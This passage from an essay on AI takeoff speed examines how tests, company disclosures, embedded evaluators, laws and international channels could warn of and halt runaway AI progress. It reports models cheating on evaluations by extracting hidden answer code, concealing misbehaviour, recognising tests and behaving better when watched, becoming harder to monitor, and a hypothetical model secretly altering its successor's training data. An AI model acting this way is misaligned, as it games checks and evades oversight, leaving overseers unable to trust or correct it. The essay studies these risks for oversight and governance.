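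Models still have some room to improve on ARC-AGI-3, but its early scores gave little warning. Nobody could have told from a score of 0.5% whether models were six months or six years from solving most of the games. A test needs some tasks that current models can nearly do, so that people can watch progress towards the harder ones.

A test that stays informative while AI ability grows 32-fold lasts twenty months if ability doubles every four months, but only five months if it doubles every month. If a replacement takes three months to build, the test's makers can wait seventeen months before starting on it in the slower case, but only two in the faster case.

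People who build tests long in advance have to write tasks that no existing model can do, and they can't easily tell a very hard task from an impossible one. In OpenAI's hacking test, for example, the agents mostly discussed the unsolved tasks while they looked for forbidden ways to get the answers.

METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks are slow to make, partly because someone has to time people doing them. Timing just one person on a task of 240 working hours takes six weeks, the entire length of a six-week takeoff.

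Cheating makes the readings even less certain. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. Excluding the cheating attempts gives 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400.

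The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is more than four and a half doublings. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the choice of how to score cheating shifts the result by about eighteen months of progress, more than twice the seven months of warning in the example. A company could act on the highest figure to be safe, but it might then install an expensive safeguard a year and a half early.

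METR didn't treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It based its judgment that Sol could not fully automate AI research partly on other scores OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities. In a slow takeoff, that trend is a reasonable guide when a test fails. A fast takeoff is likely to break sharply from the trend, so people could no longer rely on it.

### Models that recognise a test

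A behavioural test can also fail because the model detects that it is being tested. The model may then behave better than it would in deployment, or hide an ability that would trigger a safeguard.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, measured how often a model's reasoning showed signs that it recognised a test. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. The true rate may have been higher, since a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that affects its behaviour.

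Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but otherwise misbehaves in 10% of cases. If it recognises 2% of tests, testers will see it misbehave in 9.8% of all tests. If it recognises 20.6%, they will see it misbehave in 7.9%, and might report that the fault had become a fifth less common even though the model's ordinary behaviour hadn't changed. They would still notice a fault this frequent. But if the model recognised 99% of tests, it would misbehave in only one test in a thousand, and they could easily miss it.

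Better scores can be a bad sign. Sol reasoned a lot about its test environment, and OpenAI told METR about incidents in which Sol had concealed misbehaviour. But METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because a company that catches such faults would probably also catch a model systematically seeking power. METR said it might worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, because that model could have learned to evade detection. OpenAI has since reported that Astra breaks fewer restrictions than Sol and that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor.

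A slow takeoff gives researchers time to work on this. They can compare test results with records of a model's ordinary work, and use those records to build new tests that a model has trouble distinguishing from ordinary work. In a fast takeoff, they would have to rely on tests designed for earlier models. The 2025 result suggests that test recognition can rise tenfold within a single training run, so a trigger that worked on one model could fail on the next.

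### Signs that takeoff has begun

The start of takeoff can itself be a trigger for action. Cotra's plan to redirect AI labour, for example, requires people to notice when AI begins to automate AI research. In her 80,000 Hours interview, she said it is hard to find signs that are early enough to act on and solid enough to convince sceptics. Benchmark scores come early, but she didn't think anybody would sound the alarm over them, because scores level off and people then make a harder benchmark. The clearest sign would be a company making discoveries faster than before, but that would come very late.

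Measures of how a company uses its own AI fall somewhere in between. Chief executives sometimes boast about the share of their code that AI writes, but Cotra would rather know the share of code changes that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. Having people approve everything is one limit on the speed of research, and a rise in this share would show that a company was removing it.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is the most detailed published measure of this kind. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, it rates research tasks on a scale developed by Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task if it can do most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The share of Anthropic's AI research at this level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% was at or above the next level down, where AI does large parts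 of a task under close direction. Anthropic said that Claude was not yet fully autonomous in any area it measured.

The index might give useful warning. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads research at Anthropic by mid-2027 and may almost fully automate it by the end of that year. If this is right, the August reading came about sixteen months before near-full automation, enough time for the ten months of preparation in the earlier example. But the date is very uncertain, because the last few tasks could be much harder to automate than the first quarter, or AI could speed up their automation.

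OpenAI instead announced a milestone in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). It said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Outsiders learn less from a milestone than from a regularly updated index, because they can't see how quickly the company is approaching the next milestone.

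Measures like these require companies to disclose what they do with models they haven't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes three such models at Anthropic, which finished training between July and October 2026. Someone looking only at public models could argue, Mowshowitz notes, that progress had not sped up apart from one jump, but that argument fails once the internal models are included.

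Cotra would like companies to publish their best internal scores every three months, whether or not they release anything. Between reports, ability would grow by a factor of about 1.7 at the slower rate in the earlier example and by a factor of eight at the faster rate. A six-week takeoff could begin and end between reports.

Anthropic has also published figures on how it supervises AI at work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. Automated monitors checked every action and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Other monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reached a person. If that share falls as the number of agents grows, people outside the company could see that it was relying more on AI to monitor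 AI.

During a sample week in July, about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven research at Anthropic went to safety. Publishing this figure regularly would show whether the company was redirecting AI labour to safety, as Cotra hopes, although computing power is an imperfect measure of effort.

### Companies that measure themselves

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work for its index, and OpenAI judged for itself that it had reached its research-intern milestone. Companies have reasons to distort such measures in both directions. Cotra pointed out that news of rapid progress attracts competitors' attention, while news of slow progress discourages investors. A company may also prefer a result just below the threshold at which it has promised to do something expensive.

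Even an honest company can mislead itself by asking its staff how much AI helps them. Cotra described a randomised trial by METR in which software developers worked more slowly with AI than without it. In a later survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged AI's effect on their work before. Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, whereas METR estimated that the company's overall progress had sped up roughly twofold.

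In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used such a survey to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or its weaker models automating research. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate because the survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also said that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

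METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests and the absence of reported automation had since provided better evidence. In this case, waiting a few months made up for a weak assessment. People in a fast takeoff couldn't count on having those months, so METR's request for more leading indicators (measures that change before the danger arrives) matters most if takeoff is fast.

Outsiders can sometimes infer a lot from one disclosed number. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to this figure, and all implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

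But a company also chooses which numbers to disclose and how to describe them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of an Anthropic report from August. In the public version, the company reported a considerable speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement may have been accurate, but readers couldn't tell how close the figure was to two.

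### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why outsiders need access to more than a finished model. A misaligned model could do serious damage inside a company long before release, for instance by corrupting its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had picked up their behaviour during training, weeks before an outside tester would have received a finished model.

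Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

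In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements OpenAI signed with four outside assessors in November, but argues that they give the assessors less access than Altman had pledged.

The companies also choose their own evaluators, who may hesitate to offend them. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. That removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access still has a reason not to offend it. Laws requiring audits could reduce this dependence.

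An earlier project shows what insiders can learn and how little of it may reach the public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided scores for unreleased models, internal research data and about fifteen staff interviews. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. As quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

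His argument is stronger if takeoff may be fast, because a leaked method could then cause damage before anybody could respond. But redactions also do more harm in a fast takeoff. Cotra doubts that a small group of officials with secret information could interpret it quickly enough, or persuade others to listen. She thinks an alarm about runaway AI progress would need a public debate in which sceptical experts could examine the data and change their minds.

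Evaluators need time to learn how a company works. METR's view of what might limit Anthropic's progress changed several times as METR received more detailed information. The investigation took eleven weeks. In that time, AI's ability would grow about 1.5-fold if it doubled every four months and nearly sixfold if it doubled every month. Evaluators who arrived at the start of a six-week takeoff would still be learning how the company works when the takeoff ended.

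Evaluators' findings also have to affect what the company does. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific safety claims by the company, and warns that their work may achieve little if it carries little weight in decisions. After METR published its assessment in November, Cotra, who now works there, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. McCandlish said that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own view of where it stood. A delay of a few weeks does little harm in a takeoff lasting years, but for one lasting weeks, evaluators would need to be in place already, with permission to publish a short warning within days and an agreement with the company about how it will respond.

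## What governance can do at each speed

A correct and timely warning helps only if somebody has the power to act on it. Reactive governance means officials wait for a warning shot and then write rules. Prepared governance means they settle beforehand which results should trigger a halt, who decides, what legal powers that person has, how to reach other governments securely, and how companies will stop training. Most regulation is reactive because lawmakers know more about a harm, and voters care more about it, after it has happened.

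The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 gives some idea of how long a reaction takes. Eighty days after it began, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). The accord calls for internal teams to monitor what AI can do, outside auditors, and a board committee to oversee their reports. According to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*, it is voluntary and nonbinding, and the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI in November.

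A three-month takeoff that started on the day of the attack would have ended in October with little more than these promises in place. A three-year takeoff would have lasted until July 2029, which might have given lawmakers time to pass a law, see how it worked and amend it.

### One alarm, two takeoffs

Suppose takeoff has just begun, and evaluators at an American company find that an unreleased model has secretly altered the training data for its successor. Unless somebody intervenes, AI ability will grow a thousandfold over the takeoff. The table gives invented times for each step from the discovery to an enforced halt.

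| Step | Without preparation | With preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the finding | 21 days | 3 days |
| Tell the government | 15 days | 1 day |
| Decide whether to halt training | 60 days | 2 days |
| Obtain the legal power to enforce a halt | 180 days | None |
| Get rivals at home and abroad to halt too | 120 days | 7 days |
| Stop the training runs and check that they have stopped | 30 days | 3 days |
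| Total | 426 days | 16 days |

The company first has to rule out a bug or a misleading test. This could take weeks, but embedded evaluators could settle it in days if everyone has already agreed that two independent reproductions are enough.

How soon the government hears about the problem depends partly on where the company operates. California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while from January 2027 New York will give them 72 hours, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Illinois will also allow 72 hours, or 24 if somebody is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, as Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027* reports. New York's 72 hours begin when a company determines that an incident has happened, or learns facts that make this reasonable to believe. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents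 to the attack on Hugging Face, so a short deadline may not help much if nobody recognises that an incident has happened.

Someone in government must then decide what to do. If no official clearly has that job, several agencies may each spend weeks on their own assessment. In November, members of the House of Representatives founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that plans to respond rapidly to AI incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Its role is to find the causes and inform Congress, so it could advise a decision-maker but couldn't order a halt.

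If the law doesn't clearly allow a halt, the government has to persuade the company to stop, pass a new law, or stretch an old one and risk losing in court. Even a lawful halt at one company may achieve little if its competitors keep going. Officials need to show those competitors and other governments that the danger is real without revealing a method that would help them go faster.

Finally, engineers have to stop the training without destroying the evidence or cutting off hospitals and power companies that use older models. A rehearsal would show them which computers the model can reach, who can shut each one down, and whether any copies keep running.

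Without preparation, the halt comes fourteen months after the alarm is raised. In a three-year takeoff, AI is by then about 15 times as capable as it was at the alarm, but 22 months of the takeoff would still remain. A three-month takeoff would have ended eleven months before the halt. With every preparation in place, AI becomes only 1.1 times as capable between the alarm and the halt in the three-year takeoff, and 3.4 times as capable in the three-month one.

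In a three-year takeoff, each preparation is useful on its own. For example, a law that already permits a halt saves 180 of the 426 days a halt would otherwise take. In a three-month takeoff, that law alone changes nothing, because the other steps still take 246 days. But if everything else is ready, an understanding with rivals cuts the time to halt from 129 days to 16. Anyone preparing for a fast takeoff therefore has to identify every step that would still delay a halt too long, and may see no benefit until all of them are shortened.

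A fast takeoff also forces officials to act on weaker evidence. If they took 21 days to confirm the finding instead of three, ability would grow by a further 12% in the three-year takeoff, but almost fourfold in the three-month one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares this problem to the Cuban Missile Crisis, which would have lasted 31 hours if events had moved ten times as fast. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course with only 24 hours to decide. Rehearsals let people do some of their thinking before the crisis, but if the real alarm differs from the rehearsed one, they could still halt needlessly or fail to halt when they should.

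### How long laws take

The example allows 180 days for a new law, which is optimistic. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most powerful models, on July 23, 2026. Nearly four months later, Trahan released an outline of a revised version but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A three-month takeoff could have started and finished between the bill's introduction and the release of that outline.

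A law's duties usually begin long after it is signed. The last column of the table shows how much of a three-year takeoff would remain when those duties begin if the takeoff started when the law was signed or, for the EU AI Act, entered into force.

| Law and duty | Starting point | Duty or power begins | Lead time | Remaining takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, incident reports | July 2026 | January 2027 | 6 months | 30 months |
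| New York's RAISE Act | March 2026 (final version) | January 2027 | 9 months | 27 months |
| Illinois SB 315, outside audits | July 2026 | 2028 | At least 18 months | At most 18 months |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | August 2024 | August 2026 | 24 months | 12 months |
| EU duties for high-risk uses, first group | August 2024 | December 2027 | 40 months | None |
| EU duties for high-risk uses, second group | August 2024 | August 2028 | 48 months | None |

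None of these measures could begin within a three-month takeoff unless lawmakers had already passed it. The lead times also don't include the years of work before a law passes. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than five years before it could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). It requires outside auditors to examine companies' safety practices every year (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). Annual audits could guide several improvements over a three-year takeoff, but a three-month takeoff might fall entirely between two audits.

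New York's RAISE Act covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and puts the heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and send the state a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state opened its registration portal on November 10 and that its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit a week later. During a three-month takeoff, a company might file only one quarterly summary.

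These laws mainly make companies disclose risks, and disclosure by itself doesn't stop a training run. Infobae reports a maximum fine in New York of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the larger fine is about 0.004% of the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. This authority would help with many dangers, but not with the model in the example, which does its damage before release.

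Lawmakers can also replace or postpone a law before it takes effect. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, scheduled it to take effect on June 30, 2026, and replaced it with a narrower one six weeks before that date. The new version drops the requirements for annual impact assessments and a risk management programme (Jones Walker, *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone*, 2026). A July 2026 amendment postponed the EU's high-risk rules, which cover AI in areas such as hiring and education, to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

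Federal law could also weaken the American state laws. The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new obligations on AI developers over risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's November outline would let states keep stronger rules and, according to Lau and colleagues, adds disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. A separate House draft would stop states from making certain AI laws for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. A freeze that long could last through an entire three-year takeoff.

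### Lines between governments

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on advanced AI and to create a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which refer to "SI incidents" in the American version and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one. What counts as an incident matters more than the name. In the imagined alarm, the model has harmed nobody outside the company, so an official might not think to report it to another government.

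A channel also has to work when relations are bad. China suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it fifteen months later but then rarely used it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. A three-month takeoff could easily happen entirely within such a gap, and although a three-year takeoff could outlast it, the most dangerous stage might still come while the channel was down.

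*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to talk regularly before they face an AI crisis. Officials would learn whom to call and what kind of evidence the other country believes. A record of past messages would also make it easier to tell a real alarm from an attempt to slow a competitor down.

Progress since September has been modest. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19 and promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control.

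### Why a slow takeoff might not help institutions

Cotton-Barratt and Ord share the usual view that a slower takeoff is better because it gives people more time to respond. For example, Americans elect a Congress every two years, so a three-year takeoff would give them at least one chance to replace it, while a three-month takeoff would have only about a one-in-eight chance of including an election. In an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 elections, which gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But a slow takeoff also gives the world time to change in ways that make institutions less useful.

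Rules that fit AI at the start of takeoff may not fit it a few years later. New York's law, for example, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after three years a company could match a model trained at that threshold today with 4% as much computing. The law would still cover developers that train much larger models, but it might miss a growing number of companies with models as capable as those that are dangerous today. Over three months, the same rate of improvement would reduce the required computing by only about a quarter.

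Larger social changes could make whole institutions irrelevant. If AI replaces a large share of office workers, unemployment and unrest might bring down governments or leave them with little attention for anything else. An agency designed to inspect five companies might have to inspect five thousand. This is a good reason not to put too much effort into detailed rules for a distant stage of takeoff, but less of a reason to neglect general preparations, such as training officials who understand AI, letting regulators revise their thresholds, and staying in contact with other governments. It also isn't a reason to prefer a fast takeoff, since institutions that have no time to act are irrelevant too.

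A slow takeoff might lead people to take many small risks without examining any of them. Suppose companies train thirty models, each only slightly more able than the last, and each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 26%. A single leap with a 20% chance of catastrophe would be safer, but it would look much more alarming and might face far more scrutiny. Each harmless release could also make the next warning less believable, and people who depend on AI at work could become less willing to give it up.

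Physicists have twice checked whether a specific step could cause a global catastrophe before taking it. Before the first nuclear test, they calculated whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire, and before CERN switched on its largest particle collider, they checked whether it could destroy the Earth. They found no serious danger in either case and went ahead. These cases show that people can assess a danger in advance when they know exactly which step might be fatal, but not that the physicists would have given up either project if the answer had been less reassuring.

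A fast takeoff may not have an obvious threshold. If AI improves itself through many small changes to its software, developers might learn they have crossed the threshold only when progress speeds up sharply. In a slow takeoff, governments can create visible thresholds by requiring a thorough review each time AI reaches a specified level of ability. This removes much of the advantage that a single leap has over gradual progress, provided people keep taking the reviews seriously after the first few models pass.

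The most worrying objection is that a longer takeoff gives more companies and countries time to join the race. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of honouring a halt, the chance that all of them do is 73% with three developers but only 35% with ten. Each extra competitor also makes it harder for a company to accept the cost or delay of safer methods.

But a slow takeoff also brings more warning shots, which can make competitors more willing to cooperate. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, two months after the attack on Hugging Face. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) cautions that carrying out the agreement is harder than reaching it. Extra time helps institutions overall if warnings lead to binding limits before there are too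 many competitors. If they lead only to more statements, the longer race could be more dangerous.

### Preparing to slow down

People can slow a fast takeoff if they have a way to restrain AI development when the takeoff begins. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about how to gain this ability. They warned that AI research might soon accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories asked the American government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to control the pace of automated AI research.

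The letter calls for the option to slow down, not an immediate slowdown, so people who disagree about takeoff speed can support it. Someone who expects a slow takeoff may still want that option in case they are wrong. Developing it takes a long time because governments must agree on limits and find ways to check that nobody secretly breaks them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would host embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on unchecked growth, and governments would seek global cooperation, especially with China. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports Amodei's view that companies may need limited exemptions from competition law to coordinate, and that any agreement with an authoritarian government must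 address secret cheating. He would use the extra time for better operations, alignment, interpretability and testing.

Amodei prefers checkpoints to an open-ended pause. When a model reaches a certain level of ability, its developer would have to show that it has specific safety properties before developing it further or deploying it. Progress would then slow down most when safety research fell behind. A fixed delay, such as the headline's 90-day wait, would double the length of a three-month takeoff but make a three-year takeoff only a twelfth longer.

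In a second essay, published on November 30, Amodei argues that such measures should be law. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he wants companies to assess the risks before each new training run and before they use a model internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that were too dangerous. The risk assessments matter more for the imagined alarm, because they would take place before a model can interfere with its successor.

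OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied within hours with a different proposal, for flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Such a limit would restrict how far takeoff goes rather than its speed. It would require a good measure of superhuman ability, and existing tests already work poorly on less capable models.

The value of a slowdown also depends on how well people use it. Take the earlier example with five hidden faults, and suppose one round of correction takes three months. A six-month halt then raises the number of rounds from one to three in a three-month takeoff, and from 12 to 14 in a three-year takeoff.

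| Chance of removing each fault per round | Three-month takeoff | Three-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | From 0.03% to 3% | From 70% to 80% |
| 50% | From 3% to 51% | Already over 99% |

If correction works poorly, the halt adds more to the chance of success in the slow takeoff than in the fast one. If correction works well, the halt has enormous leverage in the fast takeoff and almost none in the slow one. The abilities to slow down and to find faults therefore make each other more valuable when takeoff is fast.

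### When a slowdown is worth most

A slowdown near the dangerous stage lets researchers study systems much more like the ones they have to make safe. Suppose ability grows a thousandfold over three years. If researchers get six extra months halfway through the first year, they work with a model about 1/300 as able as the final one, but if they get those months half a year before the end, their model is about a third as able. Researchers can also use much better AI labour in a later slowdown, and officials may find it easier to win support for a halt once the danger is more obvious.

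It is hard to know when the dangerous stage is near. In a three-month takeoff with the same total growth, waiting one month too long means halting a system ten times as capable. People can reduce this risk by slowing down gradually as AI passes each checkpoint, so they don't have to time a single halt perfectly.

An early halt can also leave less time later, when AI is stronger. Suppose better chips account for half of AI progress and keep coming during a six-month halt in training. When training resumes, developers can quickly make up three months of the missed progress. The halt has then added six months with weaker AI but removed three with stronger AI, so it is worthwhile only if a month with stronger AI is worth less than two months with weaker AI. A halt that also limited chip production would avoid much of this loss.

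Altman's 2023 argument for an early, gradual takeoff rests partly on the same fear that chips will accumulate. The political argument for starting early is that only a handful of companies can train the most powerful models, many of their leaders accept that AI could be dangerous, and their computing centres are hard to hide. A later takeoff may face more competitors, more of them in China, and cheaper ways to train a model. Starting early would also let governments learn from powerful systems in use before anybody builds a superintelligence.

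However, an equally gradual takeoff that started later would be even better, because people would have more years to prepare. The argument works only if starting early makes takeoff slower. A company can start takeoff earlier by working faster, but it can't then choose to make it slow, because the speed depends on the technology and on what everybody else does. If software improvements alone can get AI to superintelligence, people would lose years of preparation and still face a fast takeoff. Governments could also keep chips from piling up by restricting their production, which relies on a fragile supply chain with few alternative suppliers.

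### Promises and opposition

A company's promise to slow down is unreliable if its competitors don't make the same promise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). If the leading companies are only about a month apart when takeoff begins, as Cotra expected, the new policy may not require Anthropic to pause even if its safeguards are inadequate, as the old pledge would have.

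Anthropic has since slowed down once without waiting for its competitors. In his second essay, Amodei said it was delaying the main stage of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to work such as safety and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following them. Smaller experiments continue, which will make up for part of the delay. Six weeks is half of a three-month takeoff, so a delay like this could matter a lot if every leading company did the same.

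Amodei hopes that responsible practices at Anthropic will push its rivals to adopt them too. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz agrees that this sometimes works, but points out that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence sooner. He considers even its best practices woefully inadequate for that danger. If he is right, a slowdown has to give people time to develop much better methods, not just to apply existing ones more carefully.

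Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Letting each company decide whether to delay can work for faults that would hurt its own customers. It works less well if a delay gives the lead to a less careful rival, or if the company underestimates the danger to everyone else.

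Trump has opposed binding limits on AI at home and abroad. In February, his administration called Fiefia's Utah AI safety bill "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In September, Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026). At the November summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he rejected global rules that he said could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

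Even a president who decided quickly after the imagined alarm would need reliable evidence, the legal power to stop a training run, and an understanding with China that makes stopping worthwhile. In a three-year takeoff, Trump or his successor could change course after a serious warning and still have time to arrange these, but in a three-month takeoff he would have to rely on whatever earlier governments had prepared.
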